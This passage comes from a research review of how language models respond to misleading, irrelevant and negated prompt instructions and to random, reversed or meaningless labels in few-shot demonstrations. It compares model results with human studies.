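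All these label-word tests used few-shot training, which limits what they can show about zero-shot prompting. Nothing in the prompt says that "cat" stands for entailment, so without examples even a model with perfect understanding could only guess. With reversed labels, such a model would get nearly every item wrong. The tests measure how quickly a model learns a new link between words and answers when it already strongly associates "yes" and "no" with those answers. Later zero-shot experiments tested how a model responds when the prompt itself offers "agree" and "disagree" as choices.

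The comparison between the misleading template and the cat/dog labels is uneven. With the misleading template, T0 could keep using "yes" for true statements, as it had throughout meta-training, and only had to disregard the misleading question. With "cat" and "dog", it had to newly associate those words with true and false. The result is good evidence that much of what T0 learned is tied to the label words, but weaker evidence that it ignores instructions.

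Even small changes to the answer text affected the results. Adding a hint such as "True or false?" to a template often lowered accuracy. For the same item, GPT-3 often assigned a higher probability to "yes" than to "no" but a lower probability to "Yes" than to "No", so an evaluator could get a different answer by capitalizing the answer words.

### Competence and compliance

Webson and Pavlick argue that good accuracy with good prompts cannot establish understanding if bad prompts lead to the same accuracy. They consider a difference in performance between template types necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Since most models showed little or no difference between instructive and irrelevant templates, they doubt that these models use instructions the way people do.

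They discuss two ways in which a model could understand an instruction and still show this pattern. One is a lack of competence, because a clear instruction cannot help if the task is too hard. This applies to most of the models at zero shots, so the study concentrates on few-shot training, after which the models clearly could do RTE. But a model may do well on RTE by relying on superficial features such as shared words, without judging entailment. If so, the meaning of the instruction might start to matter only once the model could do the task properly.

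Webson and Pavlick reply that their models did reasonably well in preliminary tests on HANS, a dataset built to expose such shortcuts. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, found the opposite with RoBERTa, a model of similar size to ALBERT. They fine-tuned it with a prompt on 16 entailment examples per label. On HANS it scored 98.7% where shared words pointed to the right answer and 7.4% where they pointed to the wrong one. For example, it judged that "The president advised the doctor" entails "The doctor advised the president". When the training examples came from another entailment dataset, the scores were 91.3% and 31.7%.

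Kavumba and colleagues used a different model and different training data, so their result does not directly contradict the one for ALBERT, but it makes the competence objection hard to dismiss for small models. A model that judges entailment by counting shared words would give similar answers to a template about entailment and one about "similar words", even if it understood both questions.

The other possibility is a lack of compliance, meaning that the models understood the instructions but ignored them. Webson and Pavlick reply that a model that ignored its prompts would do equally well with all of them, whereas the models learned faster with instructive and irrelevant templates than with null templates and some misleading ones. They also consider a subtler version, in which it is easier for the models to use superficial features of the texts than to follow the instruction. Every template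 came with the same training examples, so these features alone cannot explain the differences between templates. They suggest that features of the prompt and of the data interact. The effect of punctuation on irrelevant templates may be an example.

This reply shows that a prompt's text has some effect, but not that the effect comes from the text's meaning. It also doesn't rule out partial compliance. If T0++ understood the question about grammar but had a stronger tendency to judge whether two texts agree, it would score the same 78% as a model that did not understand the question.

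### Tests on newer models

One weakness of the original design is that obeying a misleading instruction often gives the same answer as judging entailment. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) chose items by hand so that the two answers always differed. They tested most of the original templates on people and on T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People generally followed the misleading instructions, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge entailment regardless of the instruction.

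GPT-4 followed the misleading instructions more often, but unevenly. When asked whether two texts had the same meaning, it judged entailment instead on all five items. Each misleading template had only five items, so the scores for single templates are rough. Webson and colleagues suggest that more pretraining, better fine-tuning data or training on human feedback may explain GPT-4's improvement, but too little is known about the model to tell.

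An experiment in *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that stronger models comply more with instructions that go against the usual task. Four models were told to pick the most incorrect answer to science questions with four options. Qwen3.5-27B, which gets about 95% of these questions right with ordinary prompts, chose a wrong answer 92% of the time, and OLMo-3-7B did so 87% of the time. Two models with around a billion parameters chose wrong answers only 58% and 63% of the time. Guessing would give 75%, so these two still chose the right answer more often than chance.

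Larger models can still perform a familiar task that appears in the input instead of the one they were given. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, asked models to translate, rewrite, proofread or restyle texts that themselves contained a question or a task. Llama 3.1 70B correctly translated 92% of mathematics problems instead of solving them. When the text was a story summary followed by a question, it translated 9% correctly and never succeeded at the other three tasks. GPT-4o also failed on some inputs. These inputs contain a real question, so a model that answers it is following an instruction, though not the one the user meant.

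In their main experiment, Batorski and colleagues had a language model write prompts with no apparent connection to the task, used labelled data to select and refine the best ones, and tested those on new items. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks with these irrelevant prompts, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose prompt and 68.0% for prompts that a program had optimised for each benchmark. For the three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts came within about a point of the best alternative. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, prompts made mostly of gibberish worked about as well as readable ones for Qwen3.5-27B.

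These results are weaker evidence about understanding than Webson and Pavlick's results with irrelevant templates. Each test item still stated its own question, and the irrelevant prompts still included an instruction to answer it, so the task was always clear. The search also picked prompts that happened to suit one model and one benchmark. A prompt selected for OLMo-3-7B on medical questions scored 14.2% on arithmetic problems, compared with 89.7% for a prompt selected for arithmetic. Part of the gain may come from answers in a form that the scoring program could read. Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% on school arithmetic with the general-purpose prompts, which is low for a model of its generation.

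Words from training templates can also lower accuracy when they should make no difference. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) gave models trained on FLAN's templates instructions with added phrases such as "without generating unrelated text", then replaced "text" with words typical of those templates. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the accuracy of the 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2 fell from its usual 53% to 18% when the word was "questions", but by only one point when it was "answers". Guessing among the four options would be expected to score 25%, so the model must often have written something other than one of the options.

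Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, came closer to Webson and Pavlick's question by changing the meaning of a template while keeping its grammatical pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on simple facts, with each kind of fact tied to one sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly with the training wording and 93% when antonyms changed the meaning of the sentence. Accuracy fell to 13% with random words in the same pattern, and to 40% when the original wording came from a different kind of fact. The model had learned to rely on the match between sentence pattern and kind of fact, and mostly disregarded whether the sentence made the right claim.

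They then reworded FLAN's own templates for three-label entailment. OLMo-2-7B was the only model they could confirm had trained on this data. Of the items it had answered correctly with the original template, it got 61% right with synonyms, 35% with antonyms and 33% with random words. Antonyms and random words therefore left it close to the 33% expected from guessing, but synonyms, which preserve the template's meaning, also made it miss 39% of these items.

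GPT-4o showed a stranger pattern, scoring 44% with synonyms and 89% with both antonyms and random words. The scoring method may explain this. Shaib and colleagues searched each reply for the correct label, so a confused reply that mentioned all three labels could count as correct. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they do not know whether the model was trained on these templates. They also did not test models trained to reason in writing before answering.

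## How people respond to the same misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick assumed, without testing it on people, that a person who understood a misleading or irrelevant instruction would do badly at entailment. Webson and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found it only partly true. People followed misleading instructions, which lowered their entailment scores, but they did about as well with irrelevant instructions as with proper ones.

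### The test

The researchers lightly edited 22 of the original templates and combined them with pairs of texts to make 194 items. Of these, 60 had proper instructions, 60 had irrelevant ones, 50 had misleading ones and 24 had none. They collected 597 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant answered "Yes" or "No" to a single test item, so nobody could work out the task from a series of examples. Four control items followed, and nobody received feedback.

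This is one of the misleading items, with the passage slightly shortened:

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Passage | A male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. |
| Question | Do the passage and the following sentence have lots of similar words? |
| Sentence | A female rabbit is called a buck. |
| Answer to the question asked | yes |
| Answer to the entailment question | no |

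The instructed answer and the entailment answer were opposite on every misleading item, but which one was "yes" varied by template. With the paraphrase and summary templates, the sentence followed from the passage but covered only a side issue, so the instructed answer was "no" and the entailment answer was "yes". A general preference for saying "yes" therefore could not be mistaken for following the instructions across all the templates.

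The researchers excluded 93 participants who answered all five questions in under about 33 seconds. Including them moved every result towards 50%, as random clicking would, but left the overall pattern the same.

### What people and models did

Of the four models, GPT-4 came closest to following misleading instructions as people did, except with the template that asked whether two texts had the same meaning. No participant gave the entailment answer with this template, but GPT-4 and T0++ gave it on all five items, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 gave it on three. T0++'s training, unlike Flan-T5's, had not included entailment, so the tendency to judge entailment does not depend on direct training on it.

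People also defaulted to judging entailment when the instructions were irrelevant. When one template put a complaint about Middle English inflections between the two texts, people scored 79% on entailment, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. Each model answered only 12 items per template, so the gap between T0++ and GPT-4 is a single item. People's scores varied much less than the models' across the five irrelevant templates, so people were more consistent at ignoring the useless sentence.

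Webson and colleagues therefore reject half of the original criticism. Since people also do well with irrelevant instructions, a model that does so isn't necessarily failing to understand them. The other half still holds, because models that ignore a clear but misleading instruction behave differently from people. They add that entailment may be an unusually natural default, and that people might not fall back on other tasks, such as sentiment classification, in the same way.

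The human results are less precise than the number of participants suggests. After the exclusions, each item had fewer than three responses on average, so the score for a misleading template rests on about 13 people. Of the remaining 504 participants, 384 answered both entailment controls correctly, and the results for this group were much the same. Their low entailment scores with misleading instructions therefore came from following the instructions, not from being bad at entailment. But only 238 participants correctly answered both controls with misleading instructions, so people did not follow the instructions reliably.

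Some participants may also have learned habits from earlier studies. In a small pilot, 29 people who had never taken part in language research followed misleading instructions more strictly than an earlier group of 67 not screened for experience. The researchers considered this result inconclusive. If it holds up, practice with such studies pushes people towards entailment, much as meta-training may do for models.

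### Students who saw many items

Another pilot came closer to the few-shot training in the original study. Undergraduates answered 32 items in a row, all with the same instruction, and some were shown the correct entailment answer after each one. Students with an irrelevant instruction did almost as well as the student with a proper one, whether or not they received feedback. Students told to judge paraphrase did so when they had no feedback, but those who received feedback quickly switched to judging entailment.

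The grammar instruction caused more trouble. One student with feedback realised that the question was really "Is this statement true based on the context given in the paragraph", while another stayed confused. Without feedback, students noticed that nearly all the sentences were grammatical, began to doubt the question, and started considering whether the sentences were true.

The pilot had only a few students in each condition, but it weakens the original few-shot argument because people also recovered the intended task from examples when the instruction was poor. The strongest remaining evidence against the models is how they responded to misleading instructions without examples.

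### When success counts against understanding

Webson and Pavlick argue that a model that understood the instruction would do badly at entailment, and that since the model did well, it did not understand. People given irrelevant instructions are a counterexample to the first premise. They understand the sentence about Middle English, see that it contains no task, and guess the task. The premise is more plausible for misleading instructions, but it assumes that the model can do the instructed task and that nothing else prevents it from acting on what it understands.

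Cognitive scientists handle cases like this by distinguishing competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily use the distinction to discount language models' successes but rarely to excuse their failures.

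The best defence of the models is that a strong habit can interfere with an ability they have. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had learned a general method for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) but still made mistakes because of answers they had memorised earlier. Their accuracy improved once further training removed the memorised answers. Similarly, a tendency to judge entailment may override an instruction that T0++ has understood. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) treats partial suppression of a forbidden output as a sign that the model understands the prohibition but fails to obey it.

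Unequal test conditions can also make a model look incompetent. Millière and Rathkopf cite a comparison on nested sentences in which people received instructions, training and feedback but models received none of these. Once the models had a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better. Webson and colleagues agree that few-shot tests are probably a better guide to a model's competence, though they don't dismiss zero-shot evidence.

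The critics' best reply is that interference excuses a failure only if it is separate from the ability being tested. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English, for example, adds a demand that has little to do with its sensitivity to grammar. But if the ability being tested is using an instruction to decide which task to do, a habit that overrides the instruction is a failure of that ability. Such a failure is also to be expected if the prompt's format triggers a learned routine. Adding examples to the prompt doesn't test whether the model can use the instruction this way, because the examples also reveal the task.

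*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests judging a model's competence by the probabilities it assigns to texts, and its performance by its responses to prompts. This works well for knowledge of grammar, but it doesn't show that T0++ was more competent than its answers suggested, because those answers already came from comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the entailment answer had the higher probability.

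The scores support the critics' claim that T0++ did not reliably use the instruction to choose its task. But the defenders are right that this leaves open whether the model registered what the instruction meant. Settling that question requires other evidence, such as changes inside the model when the instruction changes. The comparison with people cannot settle it, because a system could understand an instruction and still respond to it differently than people do.

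### Negated instructions

Asking for the wrong answer is a simple way to set an instruction against habit. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, did this with nine datasets by changing a word or two in each prompt, such as asking for "an inappropriate ending" to a sentence instead of "the appropriate ending". As GPT-3 models grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, they did better with the original prompts and worse with the negated ones. The average of the two scores stayed at about 50%.

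The researchers called this inverse scaling, but it doesn't mean that larger models handled negation worse. Suppose a model ignores the changed word and picks the sensible answer with probability *p* under both prompts. Its average score is then

$$\frac{p + (1-p)}{2} = 50\%$$

whatever the value of *p*. As the model gets better at the ordinary task, its score with negated prompts must fall by the same amount.

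T0 and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, also did worse with negated prompts as they grew. Fine-tuning on negated prompts raised scores on those prompts but lowered scores on the originals, so the average stayed at about 50%. Three 13-year-olds who tried a sample of three tasks averaged 31.3 points above the best method for the models. The test disadvantaged models without instruction tuning, because the candidate endings came directly after the text, where a model trained to continue text favours the sensible one. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which instruction tuning did reduce the inverse scaling.

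### Newer models and instructions that go against habit

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models the same items with a normal instruction and with one that went against habit. The second instruction asked for an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Let *y* be the ordinary right answer, $\hat{y}^{s}$ the model's answer to the normal instruction and $\hat{y}^{ns}$ its answer to the unusual one. The failure rate is

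$$P(\hat{y}^{ns} = y \mid \hat{y}^{s} = y)$$

This rate counts only items that the model got right under the normal instruction, so a low rate cannot come from being unable to do the ordinary task. The table gives averages over three wordings of each instruction, with the models' optional reasoning before answering switched off.

| Model size | Accuracy on reading questions, normal instruction | Failure rate, reading questions | Failure rate, film reviews | Failure rate, arithmetic (MultiArith) |
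|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2B | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4B | 90.6% | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9B | 92.8% | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27B | 95.0% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models could do the reading task but almost always ignored the request to choose a wrong option. The 27-billion-parameter model nearly always complied, so the trend of 2022 had reversed within this model family. The reading questions had four options, so the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate of 25% was no better than random choice. Wording also strongly affected mid-sized models. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it largely obeyed some wordings and ignored others.

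Larger models still had trouble with a wider range of unusual requests in 2025. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions in Chinese and English that go against what models learn from typical training data. One asks for ten pieces of advice without lists or separate paragraphs, and another asks for exactly five right answers to ten easy questions. On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, GPT-5 74% and GPT-4.1 50%.

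Reasoning before answering helped overall, but not with every type of question. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 40% in its ordinary version and 54% in its reasoning version. On questions that asked for deliberately wrong answers, its score rose from 22% to 58%. On questions with a hidden flaw, it fell from 35% to 6%. In one of these, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the question is how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. No instruction allows the model to reject all four, so this type tests error detection more than obedience. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) also found that reasoning models sometimes replace an unusual problem with a more familiar one.

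Models can also be worse than people at ignoring irrelevant instructions. *KCIF* (2024) added instructions that did not apply to the question. For example, it told models to add one to any numerical answer on questions whose answer was a word. Performance fell by 5% to 20%.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested habit in models and people in a different way, by removing the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, again without extended reasoning. The 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

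The more closely the models could recite a riddle, the worse they tended to do on its altered version, which suggests that memory interfered with reading. The researchers excluded the few responses from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorised answer to override. The experiment shows that familiar wording misled the models, but not that people who knew the original riddles would have avoided the mistake.

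In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the ordinary version correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer to the negated version about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52% of the time. Rates across the eight models ranged from 37% to 71%. The researchers did not ask people these questions, and people might also assume that such an odd question was a mistake and answer "Madrid".

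They also examined the internal workings of four smaller open models. When these models handled the negation correctly, the word "not" weakened the retrieval of the original answer and strengthened alternatives of the same kind, such as "Paris". The models failed when this effect was too weak to outweigh a strongly supported answer, and they repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. This supports the defenders' account of interference, at least for negation, because a model can process the word "not" and still give the habitual answer.

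## Random, reversed and meaningless labels in worked examples

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the answers in prompts' worked examples with random ones and found that performance barely fell. A model that learned the task from those examples should have made more mistakes when the answers were wrong.

Later experiments used reversed or meaningless labels, which test different things. Suppose a prompt shows several labelled pairs of texts and then the Iraq item, whose right answer is "no". The table compares an imaginary model that can already judge entailment and relies only on what the labels mean with another that relies only on how the demonstrations pair texts with labels.

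| Labels in the demonstrations | Model that goes by meaning | Model that goes by the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | no |
| Random | no | a guess |
| Reversed | no | yes |
| "foo" for entailment, "bar" for no entailment | a guess | bar |

With correct labels both models give the same answer, so ordinary few-shot accuracy cannot tell them apart.

### What demonstrations contribute

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Prompts normally had 16 worked examples and no instruction, so the model had to infer the task from the examples.

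The researchers scored each model in two ways, which gave 12 combinations. Direct scoring follows the standard rule and picks the label *y* that is most probable after the test input *x*. Channel scoring puts each candidate label first and picks the one that makes the test input most probable:

$$\text{direct: } \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

$$\text{channel: } \arg\max_{y} P(x \mid y_1, x_1, \ldots, y_k, x_k, y)$$

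They then varied four properties of the demonstrations: the pairing of inputs with labels, the kind of input text, the label space and the format. By "format" they meant only that each input comes with a label. To test the label space, they replaced the labels with an equal number of random English words, which this report calls changing the label words. The examples below come from a dataset of financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

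| Demonstrations | Example | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." neutral | everything |
| Random labels | the same sentence, labelled "negative" | input text, label space, format |
| Random text, random labels | "Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition." neutral | label space, format |
| Random English words | the Panostaja sentence, labelled "wave" | input text, format |
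| No labels | the Panostaja sentence alone | input text |
| Labels only | "positive" alone | label space |

Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, depending on the model, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The result held with more elaborate templates written for each dataset and with different numbers of demonstrations. Using more than eight demonstrations brought little improvement even when the labels were correct, which would be surprising if the models were working out a rule from the examples.

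Other changes lowered scores more. Random text reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most of the combinations tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered direct models' scores by 5 to 16 points but channel models' scores by at most 2. Min and colleagues' explanation is that a direct model must produce the real labels, which it has not seen in the prompt, while a channel model is given each label and only has to score the input.

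Demonstrations with no labels, or with only labels, worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion, similarly reports that a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none.

Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. On a broader definition, adapting to a task's inputs, labels and format also counts as learning. Min and colleagues see their conclusion as support for task location, but they disagree with Reynolds and McDonell's view that demonstrations are unnecessary and consider demonstrations the clearest way to prompt a model.

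Two features of the experiments make the small effect of random labels less surprising. In a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time, so the demonstrations don't follow a consistent wrong rule. Several of the direct models also did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so wrong labels could hardly lower their accuracy. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and give those models less weight.

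When every label in the demonstrations was wrong, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

### Meta-training and the easiest cue

One of the six models, MetaICL, was a version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on many datasets to answer a test item after reading demonstrations, a process called meta-training. None of the 26 test datasets was among those used for meta-training.

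Random labels lowered MetaICL's performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. With every label wrong, it kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. With direct scoring, it kept 95% of the benefit in classification and 82% in multiple choice even when the inputs were random sentences from a news corpus, randomly paired with labels from the right set. MetaICL evidently needed little more than the possible answers in the usual layout.

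Min and colleagues suggest that meta-training encourages a model to use whatever is easiest to exploit and ignore the rest. The format is easy to exploit, but the pairing of inputs with labels is probably hard, because the model has to compare several examples and infer a rule. They also suspect that a model more easily exploits the kind of text it has to produce than the kind it only reads. This fits their results, in which direct MetaICL, which produces labels, was almost unaffected by changes to the inputs, and channel MetaICL, which produces inputs, was almost unaffected by changes to the label words.

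This plausibly explains how meta-training could produce a shallow cue, but the evidence comes from a single small model. The obvious comparison is GPT-2 Large, the same model without meta-training, but its direct classification scores were often at chance, so it is hard to tell how much of MetaICL's insensitivity to the pairing came from meta-training.

MetaICL also learned from demonstrations rather than written instructions. Min and colleagues expect their findings to hold for instruction-tuned models too, and cite Webson and Pavlick's results with irrelevant templates. Those results are only a partial parallel, because they held for few-shot training but not for zero-shot T0++.

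### What the averages hide

Some datasets in the original study were exceptions. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on the financial news dataset, and several hate-speech datasets also showed clear losses. Part of the average loss came from changing how often each label appeared. When Min and colleagues drew random labels in proportion to the true label frequencies, channel GPT-J's classification loss fell from 5.0 to 3.5 points.

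Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that the averages had hidden much larger effects. They used direct scoring on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They varied the share *s* of demonstrations with correct labels and fitted a straight line to the accuracy *y*:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ measures sensitivity to correct labels. In their own setup it was 0.309 across all datasets, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. Replacing half the labels with wrong ones, as random labelling does on average in a two-label task, would lower it by about 15. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly negative to 0.815. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels.

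The 80-point figure may exaggerate how much the model learned from the pairing. Suppose 90% of the posts in a dataset are harmless, and a model ignores the posts and repeats the most common label in its demonstrations. It scores 90% with correct labels and 10% with reversed labels.

The choice of measure also affects the comparison with Min and colleagues, who used macro-F1 for classification. Macro-F1 averages a separate score for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. By that measure, the same hypothetical model would fall from about 47% to 9%, a drop less than half as large.

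Kim and colleagues checked for this problem by balancing the labels in the demonstrations for the lopsided datasets. Accuracy became less sensitive to wrong labels, but the average slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so the pairing of inputs with labels did matter. They also found that the models could hardly do the task on most of the datasets with slopes below 0.1, so some of the apparent insensitivity to wrong labels was due to poor performance.

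Channel scoring, which produced many of the original results, made models less sensitive to wrong labels, as did a more detailed task description in the prompt. More demonstrations made them more sensitive. Kim and colleagues also replaced the labels with letters, numbers or unrelated words while keeping the pairing consistent. Models did better with all of these replacements than with real label words paired at random, so they could learn something from consistent pairing even when the labels had no relevant meaning.

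### Recognising a task and learning one

These results make more sense if demonstrations can help in two ways, which Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, which is similar to task location, the model identifies a familiar task from the demonstrations and applies what it learned during training. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels from the demonstrations.

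With task recognition alone, the prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear but not on which goes with which:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Film reviews followed by "positive" and "negative", for instance, suggest sentiment classification even if every label is wrong.

Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure task recognition. To measure task learning, they removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these for every prompt because even numbers can carry associations, such as "0" with "negative". They tested models from three families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets.

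With random labels, even a GPT-3 model of 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, but using a larger model or more examples didn't help much. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many examples they saw, while large models improved steadily as they saw more. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with numbers as labels as it did with the real label words. Min and colleagues ran most of their tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, which may be why the pairing of inputs with labels seemed so unimportant.

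Success with abstract labels does not prove that a model learned the task itself. It may recognise that the texts are reviews, infer that they differ in sentiment, and learn only that 1 stands for good reviews. Pan and colleagues accept that this would be an advanced form of task recognition. They also found that abstract labels worked less well for entailment than for sentiment, where the relevant difference between texts is easier to spot.

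### Reversed labels and model size

To follow reversed labels, a model has to go against what the label words mean. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, using several model families and 16 demonstrations per label. They reversed the labels in the demonstrations but scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% means the model mostly followed the examples. A model that scored 80% with correct labels would score 20% if it reversed its answers perfectly.

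The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to about chance but no further, even when every label in the examples was reversed. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed labels on more than three-quarters of the items. The lowest accuracy among Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, was 31%.

Larger models also did better with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". On RTE, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but did well with 540 billion. OpenAI's two smaller Codex models were near chance, while the largest scored over 80%.

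To rule out prior knowledge of the task, the researchers also had the Codex models classify lists of 16 numbers into two groups defined by a hidden linear rule. The largest model beat chance by 19 points and the others by at most 9. The models could not rely on a familiar category such as sentiment, so this result is better evidence of learning from the examples than success on reviews labelled "foo" and "bar".

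### Instruction tuning strengthens label meaning

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. Flan-PaLM did better with meaningless labels. The gain was largest for the 8-billion-parameter version, which improved by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. But no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance with reversed labels, whereas PaLM did. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves learning from examples but increases reliance on the meaning of label words even more.

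The comparison of the two effects depends on the reversed-label test, in which the meaning of the labels and the pattern in the examples favour opposite answers. Meaning had the stronger effect in that test. Flan-PaLM may still have detected the pattern, just as a person might notice that a series of glowing reviews was labelled "negative" and decide that the labels were mistakes.

The finding may also be specific to the way Google trained Flan-PaLM. Text-davinci-002, part of OpenAI's InstructGPT family, had also been trained to follow instructions, yet it readily followed reversed labels. The researchers did not compare the InstructGPT family with GPT-3 because they could not establish that the underlying models were the same.

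If instruction tuning encourages models to rely on label words because those words reveal the task, removing the words from training should weaken that reliance. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this with Flan-PaLM in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They took 22 classification datasets, deleted the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of characters from a pool of about 30,000. Each training prompt had between two and ten demonstrations per label, and the model had to work out from these what each symbol stood for to answer correctly.

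The table gives average accuracy on eleven datasets that the models had not trained on, with four demonstrations per label in every prompt. Guessing would average 42.4%.

| Model | Instruction and real label words | Real label words only | Instruction only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9% | 61.6% | 42.4% | 44.2% |
| after symbol tuning | 57.6% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 52.8% |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 50.5% |
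| after symbol tuning | 75.5% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 60.3% |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 58.1% |
| after symbol tuning | 84.4% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 63.6% |

Before symbol tuning, all three models did better with real label words and no instruction than with an instruction and arbitrary labels. Even with an instruction and four examples of each label, the smallest model scored no better than guessing when the labels were arbitrary symbols. Real label words have an advantage because they show both what the task is and what each answer means. With an instruction and arbitrary symbols, the model has to infer what each answer means from the examples. Symbol tuning closed the gap at every model size, so the models could learn to make that inference.

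Symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's scores by 6 to 7 points when real label words were available, but it improved the larger models in all four conditions. It also helped with problems unlike the training data, such as inferring a rule for changing a list of numbers from four examples. The average gain on these problems was 18.2 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest.

Wei, Hou and colleagues then reversed the labels in the examples and, this time, in the test items too, so a higher score means that the model followed the examples. Flan-PaLM scored far below chance before symbol tuning. Symbol tuning raised its average score by 26.5 points with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 with 62 billion and 34.0 with 540 billion, which brought the models level with the original PaLM or slightly above it. The training had included no reversed labels.

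Even so, the average was not significantly better than guessing. The models clearly followed the reversed labels on a few datasets, but overall they did so about as often as they followed the usual meaning of the words. Symbol tuning undid the loss from instruction tuning, but the models still did not reliably follow the labels in the examples.

### Reversed labels in newer, smaller models

Much of the later work used small open models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they could not learn reversed labels at all. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% after eight demonstrations with correct labels and 47.4% after eight with reversed labels.

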